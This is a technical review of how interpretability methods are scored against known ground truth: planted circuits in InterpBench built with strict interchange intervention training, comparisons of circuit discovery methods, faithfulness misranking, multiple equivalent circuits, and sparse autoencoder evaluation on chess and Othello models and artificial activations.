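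Correct answers alone don't guarantee a high score. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units, *h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, and outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. If *h*₁ is meant to represent the first input and *h*₂ the second, though, the network doesn't always match the program when values are swapped. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), swapping the first input gives the program two 1s, so it outputs "true". In the network, *h*₁ becomes 0.45 and *h*₂ stays at 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network and the program disagree on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, an accuracy of 81.25%. One training update made them agree on all 32.

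### Components outside the circuit

IIT never intervenes on the parts of the network that the designer hasn't assigned to anything, so these can still affect the output. Suppose the network for 3*x* + 2 adds up three nodes:

- *A* = 3*x*, which the designer assigned to *v*
- *B* = *x*, unassigned
- *C* = 2 − *x*, unassigned

The sum is always 3*x* + 2. If we run the network on *x* = 1 but replace *A* with its value from *x* = 4, we get 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, which is correct, so the IIT loss is zero. Replacing *B* in the same way gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 instead of 5. A circuit discovery method that included *B* would therefore be right about this network but be scored as wrong against the answer key.

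Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss and call the result Strict IIT, or SIIT:

*L*(strict) = Σ Loss( *y*(*b*), *I*(*N*, *b*, *s*, *U*) )

where *U* is an unassigned component and *y*(*b*) is the correct answer for the base input. With squared error, swapping *B* costs (8 − 5)² = 9, so training pushes *B* and *C* to stop varying with *x*. A third term, the ordinary loss on the network's answers without any swaps, keeps it accurate.

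The strictness loss doesn't ensure that unassigned components do nothing. If *B* were always 2 and *C* always 0, swapping either would leave its value unchanged and add nothing to the loss, although the network would still depend on *B* for the 2.

### What InterpBench contains

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, *H* was a network that Tracr compiled from a program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from *TracrBench*. The remaining transformer is the one that completes sentences about Mary and John, a task known as indirect object identification. Its circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers had proposed for GPT-2 small.

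The trained transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, so that some heads lie outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues assigned each of the program's heads to a random head in the same layer. They trained the 16 main program-based networks until accuracy on validation data reached 100% for swaps both inside and outside the circuit. Most of the 69 networks they added later reached between 99.6% and 100%.

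Many of the circuits are very small. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, counted 163 components in 84 of them, fewer than two per circuit on average. A network can also do less than its program's name suggests. The *TracrBench* program for checking whether numbers are prime applies an ordinary Python function to each token. Tracr compiles that function into a lookup table, so the planted mechanism is a memorised list of answers, with no calculation to discover. In a 2024 follow-up project, researchers also judged that some of the tasks were pure memorisation and others didn't work as intended. They considered five of the main tasks the most robust, including the running fraction.

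Khan and colleagues also traced each component back to its variable in the program and labelled its role. In the running-fraction network, for example, the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator". These labels let researchers test whether a method can both find a component and explain it. Language-model agents that ran their own experiments chose the right one of five roles for 67–79% of components, depending on the model. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. The agents' written descriptions scored lower, averaging at most 0.59 out of 1.

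### Is the planted circuit really there?

SIIT trains on swaps, so passing a test that uses swaps is weak evidence that the circuit is correct. Gupta and colleagues also replaced each component's activations with their average over the data (mean ablation) or with zeros (zero ablation), and measured how often the answer changed. They counted a numerical answer as changed if it moved by 0.05 or more. The middle columns below show the largest effect of ablating any single component outside the circuit. The last column shows the effect of mean-ablating all of those components at once.

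| Task | Swap one | Average one | Zero one | Accuracy after averaging all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running fraction of "x" | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens | 0% | 0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Detecting spam words | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Keeping only the first copy of each token | 4% | 4% | 11% | 88.9% |
| Odd or even word length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.3% |

Replacing a single component's output with its average gives similar results to swapping in its output from another input, and both tests support the planted circuit. Networks trained with IIT alone did much worse, because components outside the circuit had large effects. However, setting the output of a component outside the circuit to zero still changed some answers in half of the 16 main networks.

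A constant contribution would explain this pattern. If *B* is always 2, swapping or averaging it changes nothing, but zeroing it turns 5 into 3. Most of the components outside the circuit that had large zero-ablation effects did vary little. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable because it can put a network in a state that no input produces. In the spam detector, swapping a component of the circuit always changed the answer but zeroing one never did, which supports their caution. A method based on zero ablation would drop the real circuit and might keep a component outside it.

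The last column is more troubling. Replacing a constant with its average changes nothing, so some outside components must vary, and together they affect the answer even when no single one does. The running-fraction network was within 0.25 of its original output 84.1% of the time, but an error of 0.25 is large for a fraction between 0 and 1. Averaging many components at once may also disrupt a network in ways that have little to do with its normal mechanism.

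InterpBench's circuits are a good ground truth for which components matter when a method swaps or averages activations one component at a time. They are less reliable for a method that sets activations to zero, or for one that searches for the circuit with the highest faithfulness, because a larger circuit than the planted one might score higher.

### How realistic the trained networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared the SIIT networks with networks trained normally on the same tasks. For the running fraction task, they used KL divergence (zero means no difference) to measure how much the compiled and SIIT networks' weight distributions differed from the normally trained network's. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the SIIT network.

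They also ran ACDC, an automatic circuit discovery method, at many settings and replaced the outputs of the components it rejected with their averages. Across five tasks, the resulting accuracies of the SIIT networks correlated at 0.80 with those of the ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled Tracr networks. ACDC also tended to find the circuit more easily in the Tracr networks. The SIIT networks therefore resembled ordinary networks both in their weights and in how they responded to at least one interpretability method.

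Neither comparison measures how spread out the mechanism is, and the planted mechanism is much less spread out than the one in a language model. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the published circuit for indirect object identification changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, against 0.9% for components outside it. These figures leave out the first MLP, which has a very large effect and an unclear role. In InterpBench's network for the simplified task, the median circuit component changed the answer 99% of the time, and components outside the circuit almost never did. A method that only ranks components by effect would easily find the planted circuit but could still fail on GPT-2.

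The SIIT networks also have very small gradients (the gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network), possibly because training continued until both accuracies were perfect. This puts some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have on ordinary networks.

### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network does only one task, so it has too few features for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The 2024 follow-up project tried to train several circuits into one transformer, with more than one passing through the same MLP. This was meant to make individual units respond to several unrelated things, as they do in language models. The tasks included checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated tokens. A token at the start of each input identified the task.

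If the base input comes from the bracket task and the source from a task about letters, swapping can give the bracket program a letter that it has no rule for. The project replaced such tokens with random ones from the right task. It also added balanced strings and strings that are unbalanced for different reasons, because almost all random strings of brackets are unbalanced. With only random strings, a network can be about 99% accurate by always answering "unbalanced", and swaps rarely change the correct answer.

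It also changed the strictness loss. SIIT had swapped one unassigned component at a time, so two of them could hold copies of the same result, and one would still supply it when the other was swapped. The new version swaps a random subset, half of them on average. In the 3*x* + 2 example, swapping *B* and *C* together would hide the problem because their changes cancel, but a random subset often includes only one of them. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for their 69 later networks. The 16 main ones didn't have it, and spare copies may be one reason averaging all their outside components does so much damage.

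The project ended before anyone trained SAEs on these networks or checked whether the units really had mixed roles. It also left open how to interpret an SAE's failure to find the expected features, since the SAE may be poor or SIIT may not have produced those features. Verifying which components implement the mechanism doesn't establish which directions inside them represent its variables.

### Planting mechanisms in larger networks

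In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) planted three compiled programs in separate copies of GPT-2-large. The programs checked whether brackets balance, counted a letter and added two numbers. The training loss has three equally weighted terms: one rewards correct answers, one keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original's, and one rewards activations from which a linear map can recover the compiled network's variables at each layer. To discourage other solutions, they also replaced the part of the activations outside the planted directions with values from another example, after the last matched layer.

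Accuracy was 99.9% for brackets, 99.2% for counting and 95.0% for addition. Adding noise to the planted directions hurt performance much more than adding it to random ones, so the model uses them. On bracket strings three times as long as in training, the model was still 98.5% accurate, but accuracy fell to 2.8% for counting in longer inputs and 0.9% for adding four-digit numbers. Some of these tests go beyond what the compiled programs can handle, but Vergara-Browne and Soto still conclude that the model doesn't represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data. The planted program can therefore be used to check interpretability methods only on inputs like those in training.

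Compilers can also add an exact mechanism to an existing language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes earlier work that compiled a simple processor into the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. The paper's own method compiles a small trained network into layers added to a host model. A mechanism in its own added layers may be easier to find than one that shares layers with everything else the model does.

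Language models can now write a network's weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write a network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without tools. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Two models separately translated the weights back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

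Agents can do the same for transformers if they are allowed to revise their work. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 built transformers without any training and reached 100% accuracy on all 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting. A fresh session could rebuild each network from a description of at most 200 words, again with 100% accuracy. Such a description could serve as the answer key for testing a method that explains networks in words.

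These networks make it much easier to get known mechanisms for varied tasks, but their weights, like those of Tracr's networks, are unlike the weights that training produces. Only 815 of the Breakout network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and some are as large as 1,000, whereas a network trained on the game has almost no zero weights and none above 9. Astra also did poorly where no simple program exists. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. Goworek and colleagues suggest using written networks as test cases for interpretability methods, but caution that researchers would still have to show that they are relevant to trained ones. A written network could also replace Tracr's as the program *H* in SIIT, which would plant its mechanism in a network with more ordinary weights, but this is untested.

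## Scoring circuit discovery against a planted circuit

Each InterpBench network comes with a list of the connections in its planted circuit. Researchers can run a circuit discovery method on the network, then count how many of those connections it finds and how many others it returns by mistake. These counts can be misleading if the list is inaccurate or if another circuit explains the network equally well.

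### How the methods choose edges

In a transformer's graph, the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects each component to every later component that takes its output as input. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for choosing which edges to keep.

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time. If replacing what an edge carries changes the output by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. The order of testing matters because, when two routes carry the same information, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

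Subnetwork probing learns which nodes to keep. It gives each node a mask, a number that controls whether the node's output gets through, and adjusts the masks by gradient descent. The loss rewards accurate outputs and penalises the number of nodes kept. An edgewise version learns one mask per edge.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once instead of testing them in turn. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*,

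estimated effect = (*a*′ᵤ − *a*ᵤ) · ∂*L*/∂*a*ᵤᵥ

where *a*ᵤ and *a*′ᵤ are *u*'s activations on the base and source inputs. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*a*ᵤᵥ measures how fast the loss *L* responds to small changes in what *v* receives from *u*. EAP keeps the edges with the largest estimates. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) works in the same way but averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

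### True positives and false positives

Two rates describe how well a returned circuit matches the planted one:

true-positive rate = planted edges returned / all planted edges

false-positive rate = other edges returned / all other edges

Suppose a network has 100 edges, of which 10 are planted. A method returns 12 edges, and 8 of them are planted. Its true-positive rate is 8/10 = 0.80, and its false-positive rate is 4/90 = 0.044.

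Both rates depend on the method's settings. With a lower threshold, the method returns more edges, which usually raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every setting, and the area under it (the AUC) summarises the curve in one number. The AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen planted edge above a randomly chosen non-planted edge. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

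In a large graph, a circuit with a low false-positive rate can still include many wrong edges. If the network had 1,000 edges and still had 10 planted ones, the same two rates would mean 8 correct edges and 44 wrong ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the structural Hamming distance, which is the number of missing edges plus the number of superfluous ones. This distance is 2 + 4 = 6 in the small graph and 2 + 44 = 46 in the large one.

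Researchers also calculate true- and false-positive rates against circuits found by hand in GPT-2 small, as *IBCircuit* (2026) does. But if one of these circuits is incomplete, finding a missing part counts as a false positive.

### Results on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues calculated the AUC of all five methods on the 16 main InterpBench networks. For scoring, they counted an attention head as found if a method returned any of its query, key or value parts, because the methods treat these parts as separate nodes but the training had planted whole heads. For node-level subnetwork probing, they counted an edge as returned if the method kept the components at both ends. This may have put the method at a disadvantage, because two components can belong to a circuit without a planted edge between them.

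The effect size in the table is the probability that ACDC's AUC on one randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's AUC on another, with ties counting as half.

| Method compared with ACDC | *p*-value | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

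ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing and plain EAP. The planted circuits thus separated ACDC from subnetwork probing, which an earlier comparison on a handful of tasks, using circuits found by hand, had not done. ACDC's advantage over edgewise subnetwork probing is very small despite the low *p*-value. Gupta and colleagues say they used an unpaired test, but an effect of 0.541 on 16 networks would be far from significant in such a test. The *p*-values look more like those of a paired test, which compares two methods network by network and can detect a small but consistent difference.

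ACDC's lead over EAP-IG is not significant. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to establish that. The ranking also varies between tasks. On the network that checks whether a word's length is odd or even, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and nobody has explained why.

Yin and colleagues rescored EAP and EAP-IG on the same 16 tasks alongside their own method, which records activations without making any interventions. It uses a regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that keeps the number of connections small. Its circuits were about as accurate as those of EAP-IG, so a method can score well on these networks without distinguishing causes from correlations. Components outside the planted circuits contribute little that varies with the input, which may make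 the circuits unusually easy to find by correlation.

### Why plain EAP did badly

Gupta and colleagues suspect that EAP scores low partly because training to perfect accuracy may have left these networks with very small gradients. Suppose, for example, that the output depends on an activation *a* through the steep curve 1/(1 + *e*^(−20(*a* − 0.5))), and *a* is 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input. Replacing the activation changes the output from almost 0 to almost 1. But the slope at *a* = 0 is only 0.0009, so EAP estimates an effect of 0.0009 and drops the edge. If EAP-IG averages the slope at ten evenly spaced points from 0.1 to 1, it estimates an effect of about 1.00, which is correct. This would explain why EAP-IG does well on the same networks even though it also relies on gradients.

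If the suspicion is correct, a low score for EAP partly reflects how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. Later results only partly support this. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran EAP and EAP-IG on ten other InterpBench networks and on four tasks in ordinary language models. In two of the InterpBench networks, EAP's circuits gave the same answer as the whole network only 26% and 59% of the time, while EAP-IG's always did. In the other eight, EAP's circuits agreed with the network at least 95% of the time.

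EAP also did worse than EAP-IG on three of the four ordinary tasks. In completing sentences about Mary and John, for example, its circuits agreed with GPT-2 small 90% of the time, compared with 98% for EAP-IG's circuits. EAP therefore seems to have a real weakness, but its worst failures occurred in planted networks.

### Whether the listed edges are the true ones

InterpBench's training method swaps a component's whole output, which reaches every later component at once. This tests whether the component matters, but not which of its outgoing edges carry the information. The list of planted edges comes from the original program, and the training doesn't force the network to use only those edges.

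Geng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to run the planted circuits edge by edge. Keeping only the listed edges could leave out part of what the planted components contribute, so they kept every outgoing edge of each planted component. In one network, this increased the circuit from 30 edges to 587. Many of the 587 may be unnecessary, but a method that returns an unlisted edge between two planted components could be right about the network and still have that edge counted as a false positive. The planted components are a more reliable answer key than the planted edges, so it makes sense to score components and edges separately.

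### When the more faithful circuit is the worse one

Ordinary networks have no known planted edges to check a circuit against, so researchers choose between circuits by their faithfulness. But replacing everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it unusual combinations of inputs. A circuit could score well because it works on these inputs, even if it reproduces the network's behaviour less well than another circuit. Geng and colleagues call this change in inputs context distortion. They tested how often the more faithful of two circuits was the worse one.

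They gave each circuit *S* two scores:

*F*(*S*) = −(average KL divergence between the outputs of the whole network and the circuit), on 100 validation inputs

*Q*(*S*) = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the whole network, on 100 other inputs

For one task, completing a range of years with a later year, *Q* is instead the share of valid completions. The researchers always measured *Q* with resampling (activations from other inputs), but measured *F* with resampling, averages or zeros. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if one has a higher *F* and the other has a higher *Q*. Both circuits in a pair are always the same size, since a larger circuit might do better just by keeping more of the network.

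In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made new circuits by altering known ones, without using a discovery method. They started from the planted circuits in the ten InterpBench networks and published circuits for the four ordinary tasks, and replaced between one component and 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit. The table gives the lowest and highest misranking rates among the tasks for comparisons between the new circuits.

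| Replacement used to measure *F* | InterpBench | Ordinary language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations from other inputs | 0.7–16.3% | 4.4–7.8% |
| Averages | 1.1–21.6% | 6.2–24.7% |
| Zeros | 8.4–70.2% | 18.6–53.4% |

With resampling, faithfulness usually picked the better circuit, and most of its mistakes were small. The median loss in *Q* was 0.5 percentage points on InterpBench and 1 point on the ordinary tasks. With zeros, the median loss was about 14 points on both. On two InterpBench networks and one ordinary task, faithfulness with zeros picked the worse circuit in more than half of all pairs.

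A planted circuit can score lower on faithfulness than a less accurate one. In one InterpBench network, which swaps neighbouring elements in a sequence, researchers compared the planted circuit with altered circuits that reproduced less of the network's behaviour. When they measured faithfulness by replacing activations with zeros, the altered circuits scored higher in 72% of comparisons. These circuits agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the planted circuit did. When the researchers used average activations instead of zeros, the altered circuits never scored higher.

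In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edgewise subnetwork probing 30 times on each task and compared circuits from the same method. With resampling, ranking by faithfulness misordered from 13.2% of pairs (subnetwork probing) to 24.4% (EAP-IG) on the ordinary tasks. On InterpBench, the rates ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for subnetwork probing. Two other common measures of faithfulness did about as badly as the KL divergence on the ordinary tasks.

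These rates are high, but the average loss in a misranked pair was less than 2 percentage points on the ordinary tasks and less than 0.4 on InterpBench, so most of these mistakes were choices between circuits of similar quality. They matter more to someone who wants to know exactly which edges a network uses than to someone who wants a circuit that predicts its answers.

### Restoring the original activations

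To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of inputs, each with a loss in *Q* of at least half a percentage point. They then restored some of the replaced activations around each circuit to their original values, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair.

In 96 of the 100 pairs, some choice reversed the ranking on both the validation inputs and the held-out inputs. In 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the groups of excluded edges, typically 17 edges, was enough.

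This is good evidence that the replaced activations contribute to the wrong rankings, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause, because 50 attempts give a ranking many chances to change. A useful control would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and count how many become wrong. Geng and colleagues also caution that restored activations may supply information the circuit could not compute itself, so restoration is a diagnostic and not a better way to measure faithfulness.

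Context distortion also affects the yardstick, *Q*, because it is measured under resampling. When *F* uses zeros, part of the misranking rate arises because zeros and resampling rank the circuits differently. When both scores use resampling, they can still differ because *F* compares whole distributions while *Q* compares only the answers, and because they use different inputs.

A high *Q* also doesn't show that a circuit is correct. One InterpBench network outputs the last element of a sequence and fills the other positions with zeros. When Geng and colleagues replaced 75% of its planted edges with others, the resulting circuits still agreed with the network on 90% of answers. The output has nine positions, so a circuit that always output zero would agree on about 89%.

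### Several circuits can fit equally well

In all ten InterpBench networks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the whole network at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit of the same size. Behaviour alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the planted circuit. Circuits are often not identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that no amount of data would determine them uniquely.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" or "or". On average, a circuit had 536 readings consistent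 with its activations.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five. Some of these circuits may differ only by a harmless extra edge, so the counts may overstate the number of different mechanisms. But keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks. This suggests that single-task networks like InterpBench's may be especially likely to have many explanations.

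Méloux and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test two different algorithms for "exclusive or" against the same network. Both matched it perfectly, each in more than one place. The 100% agreement that Gupta and colleagues required of a planted circuit therefore doesn't rule out a second algorithm that also reaches 100%. They also required that swapping components outside the circuit not change the answer, which helps. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend that an explanation justify what it leaves out.

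Nobody can check every circuit in larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be almost equally faithful to the same task. A large network has so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets produce nearly the same final vector. If the network's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference between these vectors does not change the answer.

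The proof shows that such circuits exist but not how common they are. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured this in language models from three families by testing every subset of a chosen group of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. One would not expect this pattern from the argument about margins alone.

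### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits that look different also work differently. The researchers used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model must predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. On each model, they ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency ranges and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits in total.

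The circuits had quite different edges from run to run. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs for the same frequency range. Yet when the researchers tested a circuit on another run's inputs, it was 99–102% as accurate as on its own run's inputs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges appearing in the circuits for only one frequency range were not specialised for words of that frequency. Adding these edges to the ones that all conditions shared improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own. Interchange interventions supported this conclusion, since in the four larger models, activations from one frequency range could replace those from another with almost no loss.

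A test that never finds a difference would give the same results, so the researchers also trained small transformers to answer by two rules. The models had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised table after the other. Removing attention heads or MLPs confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of the models.

The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, and circuits for different rules shared 21%. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. So low overlap between circuits can mean either that the network uses two mechanisms or that the method returned two versions of one mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs can distinguish these.

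A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges the researcher keeps when running it. A looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. In the largest Pythia model, the edges shared by all conditions scored 85 percentage points higher on this test than on one that kept only the selected edges. A researcher who used the looser test would conclude that these few edges are almost sufficient, when most of the accuracy comes from edges the method had not selected.

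### Giving credit for an equivalent circuit

If only planted edges count, a method that returns an equivalent circuit gets a low score. But if a circuit got full credit just for matching the network's answers, the score would be another measure of faithfulness, which doesn't require a planted circuit.

The planted program allows a stricter test, in which the researcher runs the returned circuit by itself and checks whether interchange interventions change its output as they change the program's. A circuit that gets the right answers through a different computation should fail some of these checks. The circuit should also pass on inputs not used to find it, and when the researcher replaces activations outside it with averages instead of resampled values.

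A circuit that passes could be scored against the closest equivalent of the planted circuit. In the earlier example, the method missed two planted edges and returned four others. If two of those four form a route that does the same job as the missing edges, the true-positive rate rises from 0.80 to 10/10 = 1.00. The false-positive rate falls from 0.044 to 2/90 = 0.022, because the two useless edges still count as false positives.

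The researcher can also test whether the whole network uses the substitute route by swapping the activations on the planted route, on the substitute, and on both together in the otherwise intact network. If swapping the substitute has no effect, either alone or in addition to swapping the planted route, the network probably doesn't rely on it, and the method should get no credit for finding it. If the output changes only when both are swapped, each route can compensate for the other, and the answer key should list both.

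The original score is still worth reporting next to the adjusted one. *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends reporting overlap with the known circuit together with faithfulness, and its results for three gradient-based methods on GPT-2 small show that ranking the methods by either score alone would have been misleading. The methods found 60–67% of the attention heads in the published circuit for the task about Mary and John. When everything outside each circuit was set to zero, the circuits' faithfulness was 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22, and the least faithful circuit had the largest overlap.

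How much credit a circuit deserves also depends on the claim being made. An equivalent circuit is enough to support a prediction about the network's answers, but not the claim that a particular head plays no part, because another equivalent circuit may include that head. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) raises a related objection to its own study of circuits as evidence. If a method picks one of many equivalent circuits, a claim may change between analyses only because the method picked a different one.

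Bayat Makou and colleagues advise running a method at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This raised the accuracy of their circuits by about 5 percentage points. They could not check whether it also brings a circuit closer to the true one, because their two-rule transformers had no list of planted edges to compare with. Researchers could test this on InterpBench by scoring single runs and majority votes against the same planted circuits.

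## Scoring feature-finding methods against known features

Researchers score a circuit discovery method against a list of planted components. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns directions in activation space, so scoring it requires a list of the network's true features. InterpBench's single-task networks have too few features for a useful list, so Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their comparison. Nobody has such a list for the language models that researchers audit with SAEs. Researchers have instead used board games, where a program can compute the position after every move, and artificial activations generated from directions they chose.

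### Superposition

A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). Their directions can point 120° apart:

*f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *f*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

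| Features present | Activations | Values read for *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *f*₁ | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| *f*₂ | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| *f*₁ and *f*₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly. Two active features interfere with each other, and three cancel out. This is why superposition helps a network only if its features are rarely active, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of inputs if each is active half the time.

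Researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in toy networks trained on data with known features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how this work led to SAEs, which are meant to recover the feature directions from the activations alone. But wrong directions can also fit the activations. An SAE with the four directions right, left, up and down could reconstruct every row of the table exactly, although only "right" is a true feature. It would write *f*₂ as 0.5 × left + 0.87 × up. The sparsity penalty discourages this solution because it uses two directions where one would do, but with thousands of overlapping features, the penalty often isn't enough to rule out wrong directions.

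### Board positions as known features

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello. The models had learned to predict the next move from lists of moves and were never given the board position, but linear probes can recover nearly the whole board from the models' activations. The researchers treated each kind of piece on each square, such as "white knight on f3", as a known feature, which gives 768 features for chess and 128 for Othello.

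Their first score, coverage, asks whether the SAE has a single direction for each entry. It treats each direction as a detector that is on when its coefficient exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and measures the detector with

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is how often the property holds when the detector is on, and recall is how often the detector is on when the property holds. Coverage is the best direction's F1 for each property, averaged over the list.

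The second score, board reconstruction, lets several directions share a property. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every direction with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever any of its directions was on, and computed the F1 of the resulting boards.

Suppose 100 positions have a knight on f3, and one direction is active in 40 positions, 38 of which have that knight. Its precision is 0.95, its recall is 0.38 and its F1 is 0.54. If other equally precise directions detect the knight in the remaining 62 positions, board reconstruction will be close to 1 for this property, but coverage may stay at 0.54.

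The best of more than 500 SAEs for each game showed this kind of gap:

| Game and score | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs captured most of the board but rarely had one direction per piece and square. The probes did better, though they had the true positions as training labels. Both scores also separated trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues found that common measures of SAE quality often fail to do this. Both scores were also higher for SAEs with 8,192 directions than for SAEs with 4,096, a difference the standard measures had missed.

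Even when the true board is known, a score can give credit for features that don't track the board. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so you can guess much of the position from the number of moves played. Karvonen reports in a blog post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, that an SAE on the chess model's first layer scored 0.52 on board reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. The published scores exclude these pieces.

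### Artificial activations

The true features of artificial activations are known with certainty. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE types on 100-dimensional artificial activations with 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features.

An SAE can explain 71% of the variance and still miss most features, partly because frequent features account for most of the variance. For example, a model might have ten independent features of equal strength with perpendicular directions, two of them each active on 30% of inputs and the other eight each active on 1%. A feature active on a fraction *p* of inputs contributes variance in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), so the first two together contribute 0.42 and the other eight together contribute 0.08. An SAE that found only the first two would explain 84% of the variance with 20% of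 the features.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally frequent, the same three types of SAE still explained about 67% of the variance, and one of them matched only 3 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These SAEs had fitted the data with the wrong directions, like the SAE with right, left, up and down. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. It keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients on every input, and the researchers suggest that this limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But with unequal frequencies, it recovered only 43%.

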